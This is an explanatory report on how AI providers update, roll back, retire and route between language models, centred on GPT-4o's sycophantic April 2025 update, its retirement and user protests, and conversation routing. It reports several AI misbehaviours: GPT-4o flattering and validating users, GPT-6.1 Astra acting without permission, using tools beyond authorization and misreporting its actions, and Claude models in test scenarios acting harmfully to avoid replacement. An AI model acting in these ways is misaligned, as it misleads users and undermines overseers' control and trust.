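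Expert testing came closest to catching the problem. Experienced staff talk with each candidate model before launch, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some of them thought this one felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests, but then OpenAI knew more before the launch than its public account suggests.

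OpenAI weighed good metrics against the misgivings of a few testers and decided to launch the update. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

### Six days, three configurations

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday, 29 days after announcing the previous GPT-4o update. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on Friday that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". He soon admitted that the model "glazes too much" (flatters people), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

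By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which does not require retraining the model. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows both versions, using text that someone had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt told the model to "Try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

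Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the original system message had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI later confirmed that the message's phrase about the user's vibe had not caused the problem, and other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. VentureBeat reported that Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said that week that system prompts are too blunt a tool to make a model reliably disagree gracefully. The new prompt was therefore a stopgap, and OpenAI had to replace the model's weights if the tendency was in them.

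OpenAI started rolling back the update on Monday 28 April. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. On Tuesday Altman wrote that the update was "100% rolled back for free users" and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). For part of Tuesday, paying users could therefore still get the faulty version after free users no longer could. OpenAI announced late that night that it had restored the earlier version.

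The number of GPT-4o configurations in ChatGPT changed several times during those days. In the table, "March version" means the model OpenAI released on 27 March, and "April version" means HH.

| Stage | In use in ChatGPT | Known configurations |
|---|---|---|
| A/B tests before launch | March version and a handful of candidates | Several |
| Rollout, 24–25 April | March version and April version | 2 |
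| After rollout, until late on 27 April | April version | 1 |
| Prompt change, late on 27 April | April version with the old prompt and with the new one | Up to 2 |
| Until the rollback began on 28 April | April version with the new prompt | 1 |
| Rollback, 28–29 April | April version with the new prompt, and March version | 2 |
| After the rollback | March version | 1 |

From 24 to 29 April, OpenAI therefore used at least two checkpoints in three configurations. There may have been more configurations, because the company did not publish the system prompt it used with the restored March version. If it kept the new anti-flattery wording, the rollback restored the old weights but not the old system prompt, and users got a combination that OpenAI may never have offered before.

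OpenAI did not publish traffic shares for the rollback either. Suppose free users sent 80 percent of the requests and all of them were moved back before any paying user was. At that point, the March version would have had 80 percent of the traffic and the April version 20 percent, which gives an effective number of about 1.47. A user's subscription also affected which version answered, so a free user and a paying user who compared answers on Tuesday morning could have been using different models.

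### Whether the API changed too

Developers could use ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o through the API alias chatgpt-4o-latest. OpenAI released the March version in ChatGPT and under this alias on the same day. It also planned to bring the improvements to a dated API model within weeks, according to the announcement that users discussed in the OpenAI forum thread *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* do not mention that dated model again, though they mainly cover ChatGPT.

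Reports conflict on what happened to the chatgpt-4o-latest alias in April. According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), the update was available only in ChatGPT on the day of its release. The Decoder wrote a day later that the alias still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model. OpenAI's notes on the update and its reversal do not mention the API, whereas its March note did. The alias probably stayed on the March version, because Neowin was describing this specific update, while The Decoder may have been repeating the general rule. OpenAI could still have moved the alias over the weekend. If it didn't, the alias was behind ChatGPT for a few days, and developers who used it received neither the faulty update nor the rollback.

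Customers who had pinned a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, probably noticed no difference. OpenAI described both the update and the rollback as changes to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it had no reason to modify the dated snapshots.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies the restored version as the November 2024 snapshot, which is very likely a mistake. OpenAI wrote that it had returned to the previous version, and its notes list GPT-4o updates on 29 January and 27 March, between the November snapshot and the April release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also trace the restored model to late March and give its internal name, GG.

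The sequence of updates is hard to reconstruct, even from OpenAI's own records. OpenAI counted five major updates, but its notes list six general ones from August 2024 to April 2025. The company may not have considered one of them major, or it may have left out the one it withdrew.

### What the rollback restored, and what it left

When OpenAI restored the March checkpoint, it also restored that version's faults. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, which covered the March version as well as the April one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company described the restored model as more balanced, which may have been fair compared with the April version, but the rollback did not eliminate the sycophancy. GPT-5,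 which replaced GPT-4o as the default that August, was less validating.

In March, before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a surge of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Its report does not match the cases to model versions. The April version was in general use for only about four days, so it is unlikely to explain most of a pattern that ran through the spring and summer.

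A rollback also leaves past conversations unchanged. Someone who read on Saturday that a plan was brilliant still had that answer on Tuesday, and may already have acted on it. In OpenAI's account, the company did not mention any attempt to find or warn people who had received bad advice. The April update had also changed when ChatGPT saved memories, and OpenAI did not explain what happened to those saved that weekend. If OpenAI kept them, the March version could use them after the rollback.

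Some users lost a version they liked. Jang acknowledged that some people enjoyed the April version's outgoing, emoji-filled manner, especially for brainstorming. After the March update, a user in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* who had been writing a story with ChatGPT asked, "Can I go back to the way it was just yesterday?" An API customer with a pinned snapshot could have done so, but ChatGPT users had to wait for OpenAI to roll the model back for everyone, as it did in April.

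### Announcing updates, "subtle" or not

OpenAI expected the April update's changes to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce them in advance. Its note of 25 April described better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds", but did not mention the new reward signal. OpenAI gave a date but called the model only GPT-4o, a name it had already used for several versions, so the update was at least partly silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition. OpenAI recorded the rollback in its notes but not Sunday night's prompt change, which McLaughlin disclosed on social media afterwards.

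In its May account, OpenAI promised to communicate proactively about updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations. Its record since then is mixed. When it upgraded ChatGPT's voice mode on 7 June 2025, it warned that the new version could lose some audio quality and occasionally produce sounds resembling adverts or background music. On 6 June, it had disclosed that it was rolling back a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI had deployed that snapshot less than a week earlier, but its notes have no entry for the deployment, so someone who followed only those notes would have learned of the update when the company withdrew it.

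OpenAI was also late to disclose a change in how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before it answers. On 10 January 2026, it shortened this time for two settings and, by accident, for a third. The mistake first appears in the notes for 4 February, 25 days later, when OpenAI restored the third setting. OpenAI did announce several changes to the tone and style of its Instant models that year, but it didn't list known limitations.

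### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also promised in May 2025 to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as its hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on testers' impressions even when A/B results looked good, which it had failed to do with HH.

OpenAI had occasion to keep that promise in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the release.

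Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a statement quoted in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026). GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent on difficult tasks, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorization, or on how it told users about its work. It also scored worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

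Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, quotes the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. According to the Journal, the model continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. It was also not always honest about which actions it had taken.

HH was more pleasing but too agreeable, and GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent but too ready to exceed its instructions. OpenAI measured HH's benefit in 2025 but had no test for its harm, whereas in 2026 it had tests for Astra's harm and acted on them. This is evidence that the company kept its promise, especially on deception, which it had previously tracked but not usually allowed to block a launch.

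The hardest part of the promise was to trust uneasy testers over good metrics, though, and this case does not test it because GPT-6.1 Astra's metrics were bad. OpenAI also had more recent reasons for caution. Its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and the week before the cancellation it had disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. It might have held back a model that exceeded its authorization even without the 2025 promise. A stricter test would be whether OpenAI withheld a popular model with good metrics because a few testers disliked its manner, but outsiders might never hear about such a decision.

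OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before release, so there was no public service to roll back. It still released GPT-6.1 Sol, from another line, the next day, but Astra's version numbers skip from 6 to 6.2 because of the cancellation. According to *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a brief summary of the Journal's report, OpenAI planned to use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for further research. If so, a later model could share its base with a version the public never used.

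## The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

After withdrawing the April 2025 update, OpenAI kept GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model for another 100 days. On 7 August it released GPT-5, made that the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested the removal, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The old and new models then ran side by side for six months. Without the restoration, ChatGPT would have had a nearly clean change of generation.

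### How long GPT-4o lasted

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counted 641 days between GPT-4o's release on 13 May 2024 and its retirement from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It was the default for 451 of those days, longer than any other model except perhaps the original ChatGPT model, which Wu left out of the comparison. For nearly all of the remaining 190 days, GPT-4o was available alongside GPT-5 and its successors. Wu counted calendar days, so the 190 include the few days in August 2025 when most users couldn't select GPT-4o.

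The end date depends on who was using the model and how:

| Users | End of access to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free | 7 August 2025 |
| ChatGPT, paid | 13 February 2026 |
| API, under the name chatgpt-4o-latest | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom GPTs on business, enterprise and education plans | 3 April 2026 |
| API, August 2024 snapshot | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) |

OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives a later retirement date for GPT-4o in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions. It also says that ChatGPT's voice and image features use a "similar base model" to GPT-4o. OpenAI was not retiring those features, so models similar to GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT after the text model was retired.

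When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August, Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). But ChatGPT users got only 15 days. API customers who used chatgpt-4o-latest got about three months, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users longer notice in May 2026, with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, though it described both models as having limited usage.

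### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI (2026) explained the retirement in a notice on 29 January. It wrote that most people had moved to GPT-5.2 and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It had brought the model back because some subscribers needed time to move work such as creative ideation, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now pick a friendly style or adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that retiring older models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

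Such low usage is a good reason to stop spending hardware and staff time on a model. If GPT-4o's remaining users sent as many messages as anyone else, and a single newer model answered the rest, the effective number of versions was about 1.002. But 0.1 percent still meant that 100,000 people chose GPT-4o for every 100 million who opened ChatGPT on a given day. If OpenAI's total included free users, who could not choose GPT-4o, the share among those who could was higher. The figure also doesn't measure how much each user relied on the model.

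It is harder to judge whether the newer models replaced what people missed, because OpenAI published no comparison by former GPT-4o users. Those who had moved to GPT-5.1 soon had to move again when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o.

OpenAI's notice did not mention safety, though it may have played a part. In August 2025 the company wrote that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. According to Wu, a member of OpenAI's technical staff posted on X in November calling GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoping it would die soon. If a model encourages unhealthy reliance, its users' devotion is partly a reason to retire it. Many users rejected that description of themselves, and Wu counted 3,563 posts that objected to stigma, such as portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional.

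### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the first protest through 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, made by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked it for ten kinds of content. About 27 percent of posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13 percent described depending on it for work or similar tasks, and 6 percent did both. One user said that suddenly losing a "partner" in a creative business was a huge blow. Another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Nearly 59 percent of posts contained none of the ten kinds of content, and some accounts posted repeatedly, so the percentages do not describe GPT-4o's users in general.

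Lai also used word lists to test whether mentions of losing a choice went together with demands for rights. The language of rights appeared in 27.7 percent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 14.9 percent of the others. It appeared in 51.6 percent of posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced", but there were only 31 of those, and Lai treats the result as suggestive. Lai found no comparable link with the language of grief or friendship.

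The association may come partly from the meaning of the words, since someone who complains that a choice was taken away is already close to claiming a right to choose, even if the two word lists share no terms. The result still matters in practice, because a company can leave people a choice for longer even when it can't make a new model feel like the old one.

Wu's study covers a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting peaked around the February retirement. Wu wrote a codebook and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, apply it. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. A post could count under two reasons.

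| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of a relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11.4% |

Of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 46 percent wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42 percent wanted it to restore or keep GPT-4o. Some 21 percent objected to interference with the model's behaviour, including OpenAI's practice of switching some sensitive conversations to another model. Only 1 percent asked for compensation or similar redress.

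People who post under a protest hashtag are a self-selected group, and these accounts averaged nearly ten posts each. Wu has also reported checks of the coding for only 200 posts, and only for the reasons. On the six main reasons, agreement between one human researcher and the majority of five language models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is enough to believe that the reasons were mixed, but not to rank users' rights above the lack of a replacement, because the two are only one percentage point apart.

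OpenAI can answer some of these reasons better than others. A subscription doesn't buy a permanent right to one model, and no company could afford to keep every model that somebody loves. Attachment to a model also doesn't show that it is good for the person attached to it. But people who had built their work around GPT-4o faced real disruption, and OpenAI's usage figure weakens its case for hurrying them. If so few people were choosing the model, running it for another month or two would probably have needed little hardware.

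### Testing the claim of lost empathy

A common complaint was that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, put this to a test with GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, each ten messages long, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to an AI. The researchers sent the same messages to all three models and ran each conversation five times, which produced 2,100 replies. A language model then scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities. These are the average scores for three of them:

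| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.115). In the mental health conversations alone, they were statistically significant, but the newer models scored slightly higher. Crisis detection (noticing that someone is in danger) clearly improved. Advice safety (avoiding harmful advice and leaving medical questions to professionals) got worse.

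Some individual conversations showed much larger gaps. In one with a 17-year-old user who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. GPT-4o did better in the conversation about panic attacks, scoring 9.68 for advice safety compared with 7.64 for GPT-5-mini.

The data don't quite support Keeman and Keeman's conclusion that users mistook a change in caution for a loss of empathy. All three models scored near the top of the empathy scale, which leaves little room for a better one to stand out. The scoring system belongs to a company that the first author founded, and the researchers had not yet compared its scores with those of human experts. The study also tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5 that most protesters were complaining about. Above all, the people in Wu's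 sample wrote about trust, familiarity and a natural style, and a clinical measure of empathy may miss much of that. OpenAI evidently believed that the difference in style was real, since it worked on personality in both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Keeman and Keeman also suggest why people became attached to GPT-4o. Its empathy scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's, so it may have given more of the unusually good replies that people remember. But o4-mini's scores varied even more, and no comparable movement formed around it. Keeman and Keeman say this is because o4-mini was mainly a model for developers, so few consumers saw its best answers. That only partly explains the difference, because OpenAI also offered o4-mini in ChatGPT until the day it retired GPT-4o there.

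It is also uncertain which version of GPT-4o they tested. They called the model through the API. If they used the short name gpt-4o, they got the August 2024 snapshot, which is older than several of the updates that ChatGPT users had received by August 2025.

### The missing snapshots of 2025

The later version would have been better to test, but developers could reach it only through the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI has since removed from the standard API.

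When Wu checked in August 2026, OpenAI had still not released the dated version it had planned in March 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-4o*, the model's reference page, lists three dated snapshots, from May, August and November 2024, so no public snapshot preserves the general updates of January, March and April 2025.

Few people would miss the April version of GPT-4o. The March version, which OpenAI restored after the rollback, is a greater loss because it was probably the version most GPT-4o users had when GPT-5 arrived. OpenAI may well still have its weights, but researchers can't compare it with GPT-5 to check whether GPT-5 really was colder. Former users who turn to the API get an earlier version, without ChatGPT's memories or system prompt.

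### One checkpoint or a lasting character

The protesters asked for "4o", a name that by August 2025 had covered about seven versions in ChatGPT: the original and the six general updates in OpenAI's notes. Someone who had talked to GPT-4o since its launch had kept the same companion through several changes of weights. If people had been attached to one exact checkpoint, their attachment should have ended at the next update. Some users did object to updates, including one who asked in March 2025 to go back to the previous day's version, but the large protest came only when OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

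Wu's counts are consistent with this. In them, 11,613 posts asked for access to GPT-4o, and only 976 asked for long-term preservation, a category that includes fixed snapshots, historical versions and open weights. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because many users may not have known that snapshots exist, or that "GPT-4o" had referred to more than one.

However, a character did not survive every change. One user in Lai's study wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A chatbot's character depends partly on its conversation history, and ChatGPT lets users continue an old conversation with a newer model. If the history had been enough, Rui would have carried over to GPT-5. At least for this user, the character also depended on the model's weights.

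Most protesters were probably defending a recognisable manner that several similar checkpoints shared and GPT-5 lacked. Another explanation is that they were reacting to the name. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with wide publicity and removed the old option from the menu, whereas it had made many earlier changes quietly, and people who know that a model has been replaced may look for differences. This can't fully explain the protests, since some protesters had specific complaints, such as that GPT-5's answers were less creative.

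A blind test could separate the two explanations. Former users would talk to the November 2024 version, the March 2025 version and GPT-5 without knowing which was which, then try to identify their companion. If they accepted both GPT-4o versions and rejected GPT-5, they would be recognising a character. If they accepted only the March version, the checkpoint would matter more than the updates suggest. If they could not tell any of them apart, they had been relying mostly on the name. Only OpenAI could run this test, because no one else can have the March weights.

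### How Anthropic keeps retired models

Anthropic also retires models, but in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. From the time of that commitment, the promise also covers models with significant internal use. Anthropic wants to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors" and to be able to make an old model available again.

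Anthropic gives four reasons. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers lose the chance to study models that disappear. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models that faced replacement took harmful actions to avoid it when they had no other recourse. The fourth reason, which Anthropic considers the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The company therefore also interviews each model before retirement and records its answers, without promising to act on them. In the pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers included a request for more support for people attached to retiring models, and Anthropic then published a guidance page for them.

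Storing a model's file costs little, but Anthropic writes that the cost and complexity of offering models to the public grow roughly in line with the number of models. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the one clear exception the company has made so far. It retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but left it available to all paying users of its chatbot, and to API customers on request. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of its character, which is much the same reason that GPT-4o's defenders gave. It did not promise the same for other models.

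The exception covers only a small share of Anthropic's retired models. The company's *Model deprecations* page listed 20 retired versions by early December 2026, from Claude 1.0 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic writes there that it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", but gives no date.

Critics disagree about whether Anthropic has done too much or too little. The Decoder criticized the company in an article titled *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the commitments as beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but wanted practical ways to keep some access to old models. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, argues that retirement itself is disrespectful to models because many older Claude models express an aversion to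 it. The models' statements are weak evidence of what they prefer, if they prefer anything, and Anthropic cautions that context can bias a model's answers in retirement interviews.

A preservation promise like Anthropic's would have helped the users who lost GPT-4o only if it covered the version they had been using. A company could keep the November 2024 checkpoint and truthfully say it had preserved GPT-4o, yet still lose the version people had been talking to. Anthropic's model names make this less likely because each dated name refers to one fixed set of weights.

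Customers benefit less from a promise to keep a model's weights than from continued access to the model. Anthropic retired both versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June and October 2024, on 28 October 2025. It has promised to keep their weights, but its API rejects requests to use either version. OpenAI's customers could still use the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o through the API more than a year after its release.

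## Conversations passed from one model to another

In September 2025, OpenAI began switching certain ChatGPT conversations to a different model partway through. As a result, subscribers who selected GPT-4o, which was available again in ChatGPT from August 2025 to February 2026, could get some replies from another model. Anthropic built a similar switch into Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

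### How a conversation changes hands

A language model does not store a conversation in its weights. Each time the user sends a message, the service gives the model the text of the conversation so far, and the model writes the next reply. A provider can therefore change models between any two replies. With a router, one turn goes like this:

1. The user sends a message, and the service adds it to the conversation.
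2. The router checks the message, and often the earlier conversation too. It may apply a fixed rule, such as a usage limit, or run a classifier, a smaller model trained to sort text into categories.
3. The router picks a model.
4. The service sends that model the conversation, along with whatever system prompt it uses for that model.
5. The model writes a reply, and the service adds it to the conversation.

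The new model receives the earlier replies as the assistant's own words, usually with nothing to show that another model wrote them. Only the text carries over. The provider can store the intermediate results a model produces while processing a conversation, which saves work on the next turn, but a model with different weights can't use them, so the new model has to process everything from the beginning. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a credit that compensates customers for this repeated work.

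Providers switch models for several reasons. Routing by difficulty saves money and time, because a fast model can handle easy questions and leave the hard ones to a slower model. Routing for safety depends on the subject of the conversation. A fallback is a substitute for a model that can't or won't answer, because its servers are overloaded, the user has reached a limit, or a safety check has blocked the request. (A router can also send requests to the wrong place by accident, as happened at Anthropic in 2025.)

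ChatGPT users can't select some fallback models themselves. According to *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3 Instant Mini in April 2026 for people who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.3 Instant, and left it off the model menu. OpenAI also moves old conversations to new models when it retires the ones they used. Chats from GPT-5.1 Instant continued on GPT-5.3 Instant from March 2026, and OpenAI planned to retire GPT-5.3 Instant about three months after replacing it as the default in May. A long-running chat can therefore contain replies from three or more versions, even if its user never chose to switch.

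Routers are not peculiar to ChatGPT. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a paper on routing conversations of several turns, cites routers from Microsoft and Hugging Face.

### GPT-5's router

OpenAI made routing a central part of ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5's system card, a document about its design and safety, describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chose between them. The router's choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the answer needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". After a user reached the usage limit, a mini version of each model took over, so the name GPT-5 covered at least four models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the model families, argues that this presentation makes it unclear what counts as "the model". The survey has a point, since OpenAI used the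 same name for the product and its parts.

OpenAI kept training the router after launch, using signals that included which replies users preferred, how often answers were correct and when users switched models by hand. The same question could therefore reach the fast model one week and the reasoning model the next, even though neither model had changed. An undisclosed change of this kind is a silent update by Abraham and Bucknall's definition. A router in continuous training may change too often for a changelog to list every adjustment.

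GPT-5 may not have been OpenAI's first model with a router. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of combining several models dates from around 2018, and that outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4 had also used a router.

Soon after the launch, OpenAI let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. OpenAI also let users see which model had answered by hovering over the Regenerate button.

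OpenAI then gradually reduced the router's role. GPT-5.1 Auto still chose between models in November 2025, but GPT-5.1 Instant could do some light reasoning itself on harder questions. On 11 December OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. They got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking. OpenAI said it wanted to maximise choice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points out that Instant was also the fastest and cheapest model in the series. Free users gained control, but those who didn't know about the Thinking option probably got less reasoning than before.

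Automatic switching became a setting for paying users in March 2026. By October, their ordinary chats ran on GPT-6 Sol, apparently at every reasoning level from Instant to Extra High, and only the Pro level used GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had written in the GPT-5 system card that it planned to combine the fast and reasoning models into one, and this arrangement looks close to that plan. If Sol's levels share the same weights, switching between them changes how long the model reasons but not which checkpoint answers.

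### The safety routing of September 2025

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced another use for the router in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. It would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

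Users noticed the switching before OpenAI confirmed that it had started. Wu reports that on 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on X to what he called strong reactions to GPT-4o's answers. In the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Turley wrote that OpenAI had begun testing a safety routing system. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed for such subjects. The system chose a model for each message, and any switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

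"Sensitive and emotional topics" is a much wider category than acute distress, and could include a breakup or a short story about one. Neither announcement included the classifier's criteria or the share of messages that OpenAI expected to switch.

Within a week, OpenAI changed which model received sensitive conversations. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 Instant with guidance from mental health experts and reported that the model now handled signs of distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. Sensitive conversations on Auto or any non-reasoning model would go to GPT-5 Instant, which answered faster. People who had already selected GPT-5 Instant therefore stayed on it, while those who had selected GPT-4o were still moved to a different model. As a result, from October the system most affected people who had deliberately kept an older model.

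OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that updating the model reduced unsatisfactory replies in these conversations by 65 to 80 percent. The percentages measure the updated model, not the router, and do not show whether GPT-4o would have done worse than GPT-5 Instant. They therefore do not show that sending a distressed user to GPT-5 Instant helps. When OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users in December, it mentioned only switching for reasoning, so it may have continued to switch models in sensitive conversations.

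### Ten turns with two models

Suppose a subscriber selects GPT-4o and asks for help moving to another city. In the fourth message, the subscriber mentions not having slept since a parent died. The router sends that message and the next two to GPT-5 Instant. In the seventh message, the subscriber goes back to the move, and the router switches back to GPT-4o.

| Turn | Subject | Model that replies | Earlier replies it receives |
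|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Budget and packing | GPT-4o | Only its own |
| 4 | Grief and lack of sleep | GPT-5 Instant | 3 from GPT-4o |
| 5 | Grief and lack of sleep | GPT-5 Instant | 3 from GPT-4o, 1 of its own |
| 6 | Grief and lack of sleep | GPT-5 Instant | 3 from GPT-4o, 2 of its own |
| 7 | Hiring a van | GPT-4o | 3 of its own, 3 from GPT-5 Instant |
| 8–10 | Van and change of address | GPT-4o | 3 from GPT-5 Instant, the rest its own |

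The weights change at turn 4, and the system prompt may change too, since OpenAI can write separate instructions for each model. The earlier text, the ChatGPT name and the chat window stay the same.

The user might notice a change of tone at turn 4, but it may be slight, because models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given. GPT-5 Instant could pick up some of GPT-4o's warmth from the first three replies. GPT-4o's reply at turn 7 might then be more reserved than if it had written the whole conversation, because GPT-5 Instant's three replies are still in the text.

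Each reply in the conversation comes from a single checkpoint. GPT-4o wrote 70 percent of the replies and GPT-5 Instant wrote the other 30 percent, so the effective number of checkpoints for the whole conversation is 1 / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 1.72.

If the user asks at turn 8 which model is active, the correct answer is GPT-4o, which does not reveal what happened at turns 4 to 6. Asking would have revealed the switch only during those turns, and the user would probably have asked only if something already seemed wrong. The label on the Regenerate button might have helped if it covered safety switches, but Turley did not mention it. A researcher who saved the chat to study how GPT-4o responds to grief would have collected GPT-5 Instant's answers instead.

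### Claude Fable 5's weaker substitute

OpenAI sent sensitive conversations to a model it considered more careful. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic instead sent risky requests to a weaker model, which would be less useful to someone planning an attack. When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic said that classifiers would screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs to copy its abilities), and that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer them instead.

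Anthropic released the model underlying Fable 5 to selected partners as Claude Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards lifted. The two differ mainly in which requests the classifiers block.

After a switch, the user sees a notice, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. The menu stays on Opus until the user changes it back. If Fable 5's classifier had stopped turn 4 of the ten-turn conversation, Opus would have answered turns 4 to 10 unless the user switched back. Switching back might not work for long, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including the original request, which is still in the conversation. They also check files, search results and saved memories, so text the user never typed can cause a switch.

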